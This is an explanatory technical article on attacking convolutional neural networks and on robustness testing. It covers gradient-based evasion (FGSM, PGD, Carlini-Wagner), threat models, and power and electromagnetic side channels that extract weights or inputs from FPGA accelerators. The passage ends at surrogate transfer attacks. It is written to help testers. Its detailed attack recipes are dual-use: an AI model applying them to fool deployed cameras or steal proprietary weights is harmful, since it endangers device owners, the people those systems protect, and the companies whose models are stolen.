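# Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks: Evasion, Evolutionary Search and Side Channels in FPGA Accelerators

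## The network, the chip it runs on, and the three kinds of attack

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that recognises patterns in images and other grid-like data by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, across its input. Training sets these numbers, called weights, by adjusting them over many labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network labels new inputs, a stage called inference. CNNs have read bank cheques since the 1990s and now run in security cameras, cars, drones and phones.

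An attacker can target a trained network without touching its training data. An evasion attack alters an input so that the network gives a wrong output. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records a by-product of the computation, such as the chip's power draw, and uses it to infer the network's structure, its weights or the image it was processing, without changing the output. An evolutionary attack is an evasion attack that uses evolutionary search to find the altered input, though it usually gets its own heading.

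CNNs are still common on small chips, so they still need testing there, even though vision transformers are often more accurate on image benchmarks. A vision transformer relates every patch of an image to every other patch from the first layer on, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of patches. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) finds unmodified transformers much slower than lightweight CNNs on edge devices, which are small computers located where the data is produced. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes both kinds of network as common on these devices. *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) dates the shift towards transformers to 2021 but finds that most edge research still concerns CNN-like models.

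### One small convolution

The example input is a greyscale image of sixteen pixels with a bright vertical bar down the third column. Larger numbers mean brighter pixels. The network has two filters.

```
image        filter A      filter B
1 1 3 0      -1  0  1      -1 -1 -1
0 2 3 1      -1  0  1       0  0  0
1 0 2 1      -1  0  1       1  1  1
0 1 3 0
```

The network places filter A over the nine pixels at the top left, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds the products. The right-hand column contributes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 and the left-hand column subtracts 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the sum is 6. Each of the nine steps is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. The network then adds the filter's bias, a constant that training also sets. Here the bias is −1, so the result is 5. Filter A fits over the image in three more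 places, where the same calculation gives −2 at the top right, 6 at the bottom left and −2 at the bottom right.

The next step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 5, 0, 6 and 0. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each block, in this case 6. Filter B responds where an image gets brighter from top to bottom. With a bias of 3, the same steps reduce its results to 2.

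The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these two numbers. Suppose the score for "vertical bar" is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the score for "horizontal bar" is −0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = −2. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The probability of "vertical bar" is e² / (e² + e⁻²), or about 0.98.

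Mousouliotis and Keramidas (2026), in *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications*, write the general convolution in a form equivalent to this:

```
out(y, x, k) = B(k) + Σi Σj Σc  in(y·S + i, x·S + j, c) × W(k, i, j, c)
```

Here k indexes the filters, i and j run over the height and width of the filter, c runs over the input channels (three for a colour image), and S is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The toy network needs 72 multiply-accumulates for its two filters and four for the last layer. For real networks, Mousouliotis and Keramidas count 352 million for SqueezeNet v1.1, a compact network with 1.2 million weights and biases, and 15.5 billion for VGG-16, an older and much larger one with 138 million.

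The toy network is already big enough to attack. Raise every pixel in the first column by 1 and lower every pixel in the third column by 1:

```
2 1 2 0
1 2 2 1
2 0 1 1
1 1 2 0
```

Filter A's pooled result drops from 6 to 0, while filter B's stays at 2. The scores become −1 and 1, and the network now classifies the image as a horizontal bar with probability 0.88. No pixel value has changed by more than one unit. A person would notice the change in an image this coarse, but a photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and tiny shifts that all push one sum in the same direction add up in the same way. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make the network err.

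The output is therefore one target for an attacker. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks, names three more: the structure (which layers the network has, their types and sizes, and how they connect), the weights and biases, and the input. The structure and weights are worth stealing because they reflect a company's expertise and, often, training data that outsiders can't get. The input is worth stealing when it is private, such as a face or a medical scan. In one of the survey's examples, a hospital employee attaches an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine and steals the network inside.

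### Why networks run on FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can rewire its logic after manufacture. It contains small lookup tables, registers, memory blocks and multipliers, and a configuration file called a bitstream determines how they connect. Loading a different bitstream changes the circuit. An FPGA accelerator is a circuit configured in this way to run a neural network.

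The usual reason to choose an FPGA is its low power use. According to Mousouliotis and Keramidas, a graphics processor (GPU) generally needs hundreds of watts and an embedded GPU tens, while a small FPGA combined with an ordinary processor can stay under ten. Venieris, Kouris and Bouganis (2018), in *Toolflows for Mapping Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs*, place the FPGA between programmable processors, which use a lot of power, and efficient chips whose function is fixed. *DPUV4E* (2025), which describes an accelerator for AMD's Versal chips, reports 1.15 times the throughput of NVIDIA's T4 data-centre card but notes that FPGAs cannot match the clock rates and computing capacity of fixed-function chips. FPGAs are also used where responses must be fast, and *Data-Rate-Aware High-Speed CNN Inference on FPGAs* (2026) lists autonomous driving, speech recognition and high-energy physics.

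Engineers lay out these accelerators in two main ways. The first reuses one array of arithmetic units for every layer. The array loads a layer's inputs and weights, computes that layer, stores the result and moves on to the next, with software directing the sequence. Venieris and colleagues call this a single computation engine. It is attractive because one bitstream can serve many networks, but an array sized for the most demanding layer is too big for the others, so part of it sits idle while they run.

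Mousouliotis and Keramidas built an accelerator of this type, which wastes some of its capacity on VGG-16 and most of it on SqueezeNet. In its fastest configuration it performs 512 multiplications in parallel at 300 MHz, a maximum of about 154 billion a second, and uses an estimated 4.3 watts. Their timings imply about 122 billion multiplications a second for VGG-16's convolutions, four fifths of the maximum, and 28 billion for SqueezeNet's, less than a fifth. A whole run takes 297 milliseconds for VGG-16 and 19 for SqueezeNet.

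The second layout is a dataflow pipeline, also called a streaming architecture, in which every layer has its own hardware and passes results straight to the next. *SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) credits this layout with very low latency and high throughput, because the designer can fit each stage to its layer and does not have to collect images into batches. But the whole network has to fit on the chip, and a new network needs a new circuit. FINN and hls4ml are widely used tools for generating such pipelines.

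The layout affects how the layers' signals appear in a recording of the chip's power. One recording of a side channel during a single run is called a trace. On a reused array, the layers run one after another, so their signals should appear in sequence in the trace. In a pipeline, several layers are active at once, so their signals mix.

Small accelerators also store numbers less precisely. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the accelerator of Mousouliotis and Keramidas uses 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess. The conversion also changes how the network behaves. On the ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a third network, PeleeNet, fell from 71.2% in the original to 67.5% in the version on the chip. The deployed version therefore needs robustness testing too, because it differs slightly from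 the original.

### How the attacks divide

The most useful common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. There are three goals. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it give wrong outputs, and an attack on privacy extracts something its owner meant to keep restricted.

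Evasion is an attack on integrity at the deployment stage, after training has ended, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training samples so that the network learns something wrong and ends up with different weights.

Backdoor poisoning can look like evasion to an observer. An attacker trains the network to respond to a trigger, such as a small white square, and later shows it inputs that contain the trigger. A sticker that changes the network's label could therefore be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example, depending on whether someone trained the network to respond to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

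Evolutionary attacks are evasion attacks defined by their search method, so the three kinds of attack in this field overlap. An evolutionary attack keeps a population of candidate changes to an image, gives each one a fitness (for instance, how far it lowers the score of the correct class), discards the worst and makes new candidates by varying the best. The result is an adversarial example, as in other evasion attacks. The NIST taxonomy also classifies them this way, listing natural evolution strategies, one such method, among the techniques for evasion when the attacker sees only the network's scores.

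Side-channel attacks do differ in kind, because they break confidentiality. NIST classifies them as model extraction, a form of privacy attack, and notes that extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attacker who has read the weights off a chip can compute adversarial examples with full knowledge of the network. NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for recovering the image that a chip is processing, so the survey by Horváth and colleagues is a better guide to those attacks. They divide side channels into physical ones (timing, power, electromagnetic emission) and logical ones (memory access patterns).

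Horváth and colleagues use the term side channel only for passive observation and treat deliberate disturbance of the chip as a fault attack, whereas Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, count fault injection and voltage tampering as active side-channel attacks. The narrower usage is clearer, since a tester needs different equipment and safeguards for observing a chip than for disturbing it.

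### Stating the threat

A result such as "the network resisted 60% of attacks" is meaningless without the attacker's goal, access and limits, so the first step of any test is to write these down. For evasion, the tester might state that the attacker wants any wrong label, sees only the top label, may send 1,000 queries per image and may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a side channel, the tester might state that the attacker wants the weights of the first layer, owns two identical cameras and can record 100,000 power traces.

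**Goal.** An untargeted evasion attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, so a network that untargeted attacks often fool may do much better against targeted ones. Which kind matters depends on the product. A thief who wants a camera to miss a person can use any error, but an impostor at a face-recognition gate has to be recognized as a particular employee. Side-channel attacks aim to recover the network's structure, weights or input. Horváth and colleagues found that every published method for extracting weights either recovers the structure first or assumes that the attacker knows it.

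Evasion tests use three levels of access to the network. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to do the most damage. With score-based access, the attacker submits inputs and sees the class scores. With label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the top label. NIST groups the last two as black-box and uses gray-box for partial knowledge, such as a known structure with unknown weights. An attacker with no access can still train or download a surrogate model, attack it, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer to the target.

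White-box access is often unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case, and their definition includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a particular defence, such as adversarial training. Real attackers may not use such sophisticated methods. The taxonomy cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. A white-box test is still the right way to check a claim that a network is robust, but it is little help in predicting how often anyone will attack the network.

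Side-channel attacks differ mainly in whether they need physical access or work remotely. Mohammadi and colleagues note that attackers can often reach and probe smart cameras, drones and sensors. A remote attacker has to work through software on shared machines. The physical attacks surveyed by Horváth and colleagues assume that the attacker is close to a device with no countermeasures, can collect and analyse traces, and has a second, identical device to practise on. Many also assume that the attacker knows the input values, which is reasonable if the attacker owns the device but not if they are spying on someone else's. A tester who reproduces a published attack should include its assumptions in the threat statement.

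**Budget.** The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to the input that the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for boiling down many pixel changes to one number. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are three changes to an image with four pixels, on a scale of 0 to 255:

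| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, 0, −3, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, −4, +4, +4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, +60, 0, 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

An L-infinity budget of 4 allows the first two changes and forbids the third, while an L0 budget of 1 does the opposite. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the test covers faint noise over the whole picture or a few conspicuous dots.

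A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255. Pixel values are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, so each value may change by up to 8 of the original 255 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and if all of them change by the full amount, the L2 distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The same ε therefore sets a very different limit under each norm, and a reported ε can't be interpreted without its norm.

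Robustness under one norm also doesn't guarantee robustness under another. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 defences under several norms and reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average and worst-case robustness. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is one independent researcher's measurement with his own tool, but the advice to test under more than one norm is still sound.

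Evasion also requires queries, which are runs of the target on inputs the attacker chose. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST's taxonomy. At 1,000 queries per image, a test on 1,000 images takes a million runs, or about five hours for SqueezeNet at 19 milliseconds each. Against somebody else's web service, the same million queries cost money and attract attention. Side-channel attackers count traces instead. Someone who owns the device can run SqueezeNet 100,000 times in about half an hour, though storing and aligning the recorded traces takes longer.

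### Two cases

When a network runs behind a web interface, the operator controls what it returns and how fast. Returning only the top label moves the attacker from score-based to label-only access, and a rate limit reduces the number of queries the attacker can make, but neither measure stops a transferred adversarial example. Almost no attacker can reach the hardware, whereas anyone can buy a camera that runs the same network. A remote attacker could sense the chip's voltage only from another circuit on the same FPGA, so the tester should check whether the provider runs several customers' circuits on one chip before trying that attack.

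With the camera, the advantage shifts to the buyer, who can run it without a rate limit, open the case and attach a probe. If every unit carries the same weights, extracting them from one gives white-box access to all of them. The buyer can then compute adversarial examples offline and use them on a camera in the street. The buyer can also use the purchased unit to practice recovering images from someone else's camera. A tester should therefore plan the camera's side-channel and evasion tests together.

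| Attacker's access | Attacks worth testing | Web interface | Camera on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Evasion with gradients | As the worst case, or if the weights are public | Yes, since a buyer may extract the weights |
| Score-based | Evolutionary search, estimated gradients | Yes, if the interface returns scores | Only if the camera's software exposes scores |
| Label-only | Evasion from top labels alone | Yes, within the rate limit | Yes, with no limit on queries |
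| No queries | Transfer from a surrogate model | Yes | Yes, including printed objects |
| Remote side channel | Timing, voltage sensing from a neighbouring circuit | Timing, and sensing only on a shared FPGA | Low priority, because a probe gives more |
| Physical side channel | Power or electromagnetic traces, for structure, weights or input | Only against insiders at the data centre | Yes, with a second unit for practice |

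## Testing with the network's gradients

An evasion test normally starts with white-box attacks, even if real attackers will never see the weights, because gradients make these attacks fast and let them find errors that less informed attacks miss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes two ways to measure robustness. One is to prove that no change below a certain size can fool the network, which is hard and in practice has required approximations. The other is to find changes that fool it. Each such change sets an upper limit on the network's robustness, but a weak attack sets that limit far too high.

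Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but an accelerator that rounds everything to 8 bits doesn't respond to a change until it moves a value to the next rounding step. The usual solution is to compute the attack on the original floating-point network and then run the altered images on the chip. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, describes the same approach of attacking a smooth substitute for decision trees and other classifiers without usable gradients.

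### From malware filters to photographs

The method grew out of work on security filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Such a classifier gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attack changes the file's features in small steps that lower the score, and whenever the file gets too far from the original, it moves the file back to the edge of the permitted distance. It keeps lowering the score after it turns negative, because the filter's operator could catch borderline files by shifting the threshold slightly. The attack also includes a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate ones, because descent alone can reach regions where the classifier had no training data and its output means little.

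In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, measured in L2, that gave an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

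### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why using a simple linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, they raise the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each product then increases by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the score increases by ε times the sum of those absolute values.

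A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the calculation is:

```
shift = ε × (mean absolute weight) × (number of inputs)
      = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3072
      ≈ 0.96
```

No value has moved by more than 8 grey levels, and each one contributes only about 0.0003 to the score. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel out. With every weight at plus or minus 0.01, the typical shift in the score would be about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than with aligned signs. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the shift from aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with its square root.

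The altered bar image in the previous section followed the same rule. At the top left, each change was opposite in sign to the matching weight in filter A, so the sum fell by the total of the absolute values of the filter's six nonzero weights.

A real network isn't a single weighted sum, but near any given image it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient supplies the weights. The attacker takes the gradient of the loss, a number that training tries to minimise and that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. This leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

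```
x' = x + ε · sign( ∇x L(x, y) )
```

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇x L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell MNIST threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, and an ε of 0.25 raised this to 99%. That ε is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read the altered images. On deeper networks FGSM only approximates the worst change, but it still caused an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST with the same ε.

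### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In their tests, wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches along the FGSM direction. Earlier researchers had instead blamed extreme non-linearity and thought adversarial examples were scattered in tiny pockets around each image. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

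*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues against the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, implies that they share one. It also found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and it calls these results a falsification of the theory's basic assumption. But a line made of many short pieces can still rise fairly steadily, so both measurements can be right. The linear explanation seems to be a good approximation for small budgets but a poor description of the network's fine structure. Goodfellow and colleagues also said that it didn't explain every mistake.

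It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns help predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change the budget allows. Training rewards only usefulness, so the network also learns useful features that aren't robust, which people don't notice and attackers can reverse.

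In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on it and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. The network scored 63.3% when the new classes had been picked at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The slight alterations were the only source of useful information in the new labels.

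One objection is that the alterations might have carried traces of ordinary, visible features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage, and Ilyas and colleagues report that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The second version of their experiment answers the objection better. Every image in a class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would have answered wrongly, but the new network still scored 43.7%. Preetum Nakkiran raised a stronger objection by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't teach a new network anything useful. Brittle features are therefore one cause of adversarial examples, probably a major one, but not the only one.

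*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply to this work, notes that the earlier work treats vulnerability purely as a matter of data and features. For a tester, this means that retraining on the same data is unlikely to remove the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen this when they combined twelve separately trained networks. The combination misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples aimed at just one of the networks.

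Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, discourages it from using brittle features but doesn't necessarily make it classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each network predicted people's choices about as accurately as a coin toss, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time.

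### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one large step in a direction that it calculates at the original image. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

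```
x0   = x + random noise between −ε and +ε
xt+1 = Π( xt + α · sign( ∇x L(xt, y) ) )
```

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image to the nearest permitted point. Under an L-infinity budget the whole procedure is:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
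4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to exactly ε away. If it is outside the valid pixel range, set it to the end of the range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the most damaging image found along the way.

For an L2 budget, step 3 usually follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

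If the **step size** is too large, the image jumps back and forth over the best point, and if it's too small, the attack runs out of steps before reaching it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 grey levels with ε at 8.

The **number of steps** must be large enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range, since the random start may have put it at the wrong end. Here that range is 16 grey levels wide. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2, which cover only 14 levels. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps, which is more than enough.

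**Random starts** help keep an attack from getting stuck at one peak of the loss, which has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights. A handful of restarts should therefore be enough on networks like theirs. Restarts can still matter, though, since on MNIST going from one start to 20 found more errors than going from 40 steps to 100.

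The choice of **loss** can make the attack fail without any visible sign. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. When the network is very confident in that label, the probability is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is almost zero. Taking the gradient's sign restores the size of the step, unless rounding has already reduced some or all of the gradient to zero. A safer loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score, using the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident.

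### Two steps by hand

The following classifier has only two pixels and two classes. Write a and b for the changes to the left and right pixel, in grey levels. The lead is the correct class's score minus the other's, so the classifier errs when the lead is negative:

```
lead = 3 + 0.5a + 0.25b + ReLU(−b − 4)
```

The budget is ε = 8 and the step size is 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts from the original image without adding random noise and lowers the lead, which has the same effect as raising the loss.

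| Step | Slope of the lead (a, b) | Change before projection (a, b) | Change after projection (a, b) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | +0.5, +0.25 | −6, −6 | −6, −6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5, −0.75 | −12, 0 | −8, 0 | −1 |

At the start both slopes are positive, so the first step darkens both pixels. At −6 the ReLU has switched on and reversed the slope for the right-hand pixel, so the second step brightens it again. The left-hand pixel would go to −12, but the projection stops it at −8. The lead is now negative, so the attack has succeeded.

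FGSM would have failed here, because it darkens both pixels by the full 8 levels, which leaves a lead of 3 − 4 − 2 + 4 = 1. The step size of 6 isn't ideal either, because further steps only alternate between leads of −0.5 and −1. With a step size of 2, the attack reaches the lowest possible lead, −2, on its fourth step, when the pixels have changed by −8 and −4. The fifth step overshoots again and raises the lead to −0.5, so a program that returns the last image instead of the best one would understate the attack's strength.

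### Finding the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and looks for an error within it. Carlini and Wagner do the reverse, looking for the smallest change that causes an error. They built their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every image. Its L2 version solves:

```
minimise   ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

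f(x') = max( (highest score among the other classes) − (score of class t),  −κ )
```

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change δ. The second measures how far the network is from choosing the target class t. Once t leads by κ, the second term stops falling and only the size of the change matters. A κ of zero gives an image at the boundary between two classes. A larger κ gives an image that the network misclassifies confidently and that is more likely to fool other networks too.

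The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack minimizes the objective by leaving the image nearly unchanged. If it is too large, the error term dominates and the attack changes the image more than necessary. In one of their tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes grew as c increased. To find the smallest c that works, the program repeatedly narrows a range of values. To keep the pixels valid, it writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts w instead of the pixel itself.

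Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. One version that used the network's scores succeeded for every randomly chosen target, but the same formula with probabilities succeeded for only 44% of them. Probabilities did worse because their gradient shrinks when the network is confident. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the gradient of a probability-based loss was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited both.

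Rounding can also undo very small changes. The smallest L2 change that takes the two-pixel classifier to its boundary is −4.8 and −2.4, with a length of 5.37. Image files store whole grey levels, so this rounds to −5 and −2, which reduces the lead to exactly zero but doesn't cause an error. The nearest whole-number change that works is −5 and −3. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time after rounding, and count only images that the classifier still gets wrong. This is another reason to confirm each image on the chip.

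A fixed budget is the right choice for checking a claim such as "robust at 8/255", or when the threat statement sets a natural limit. It shows whether the attack succeeds on each image within that budget. Finding the smallest change that fools the network gives a distance for each image, which the tester can use to estimate the success rate at every budget. This is more informative when nobody knows which ε matters, or when comparing two versions of a network. For example, two networks might both fail on half their images at 8/255, but one might fail mostly at 7/255 and the other at 1/255, and only the distances would show the difference.

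The drawback is the amount of computation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, whereas a PGD run might need 20. Most of their searches had nearly converged after 1,000 steps, so a tester can avoid much of this computation by stopping earlier.

### Choosing a target

The PGD formula above is untargeted. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the target. *Wild Patterns* calls untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific.

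Results for targeted attacks depend heavily on the choice of target. It's much easier to make a network misclassify a cat as a dog than as a lorry. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. An impostor who can use any employee's identity can choose the easiest target, but one who needs a particular manager's access may face the hardest.

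Targeted attacks are also useful when any misclassification counts as a success. The tester can run one for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this procedure. Nine targeted runs per image are practical for a ten-class network, but with ImageNet's thousand classes the tester can limit the runs to the few wrong classes with the highest scores.

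### Sparse changes and L1 budgets

Gradients are hard to use with an L0 limit because each pixel counts as either changed or unchanged. Carlini and Wagner instead run their L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixels that contributed least after each run. They stop when changing the remaining pixels can no longer cause an error.

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, a compromise between limiting how many pixels change and limiting how much they change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L1 budget of 4 allows the attacker to switch four values from black to white, or to shift 127 values by 8 grey levels each. If the score is linear, the first option is better, because the attacker gains most by changing the input with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its range, then moving to the next largest. This is why L1 attacks tend to produce a few conspicuous dots.

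Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the dots are necessary. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value, tightening the cap in stages from the full range to 2 grey levels. They ran three L1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, in 18 combinations. In every combination, a cap of 32 grey levels or fewer preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success, and the median was 97%. The largest change to any value typically fell by about 80%, and the attack spread over nearly three times as many values.

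L1 attacks on ordinary networks mostly don't need concentrated changes. The exact percentages are less certain, because the capped runs of one of the three attacks also used a different projection method, so its effect can't be separated from the cap's. Results varied much more on adversarially trained networks. On one trained against L-infinity attacks, the strongest form of PGD for L1 budgets lost too much success under every cap, while another attack kept enough of its success with a cap of 4 grey levels. A tester who reports an L1 result should also report the largest single change, because the same budget allows either a few large changes or many small ones.

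The projection that enforces the limit belongs inside the loop, where later steps can make up for the change it removes by altering other pixels. Shirian and colleagues found that one attack had a success rate of 91.9% with the limit applied inside the loop, but 3.8% when they ran it without the limit and clipped the finished images.

### Signs of a badly run attack

A low success rate can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is poor. Several checks that need little computation help to distinguish the two. Each measures success only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

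Researchers can test an attack by increasing its budget to the point where it must succeed on most or all images. With an L-infinity budget of just over half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the network must give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, at least 90% of those labels are wrong. With the full range, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the success rate must reach 100%. If it levels off below that, the attack is failing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, where FGSM was the only attack used.

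The tester next increases the number of steps and restarts until the result stops changing. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Stopping at seven steps would have overstated the network's robustness by more than four percentage points. A stable result is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the attack has found every adversarial example. On the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues list, accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was still 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

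Allowing an attack to make more kinds of changes should never lower its success rate, since every change allowed before is still allowed. Shirian and colleagues found the opposite on a vision transformer, where one attack succeeded on 78.8% of images with a cap of 32 grey levels but only 63.5% without a cap. The uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples it could have used. Another network showed a similar but smaller gap, which fell from 4 percentage points to 2 when the number of runs increased from one to five.

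The attack may also be at fault when FGSM beats PGD at the same budget, or when random noise does as well as either. More steps may fix a poorly tuned attack. If they don't, the gradients may be misleading. This problem is called gradient masking, and some defences cause it. The tester should then try attacks that don't use gradients.

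## Testing without gradients: surrogate models, label-only queries and printed objects

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can attack another network and hope that the same inputs fool the target, or can query the target and learn from its answers. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, call these transfer-based and query-based attacks. Both also work when the target's gradients are misleading. An attacker who uses printed objects is more restricted, because they can change the scene in front of the camera but can't edit the pixels directly.

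### Attacking a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the tester runs PGD or another white-box attack on the surrogate model and submits the resulting images to the target. Each image takes only one query, so transfer suits web services that allow few queries. It is also an easy first test for any product that may contain a public network.

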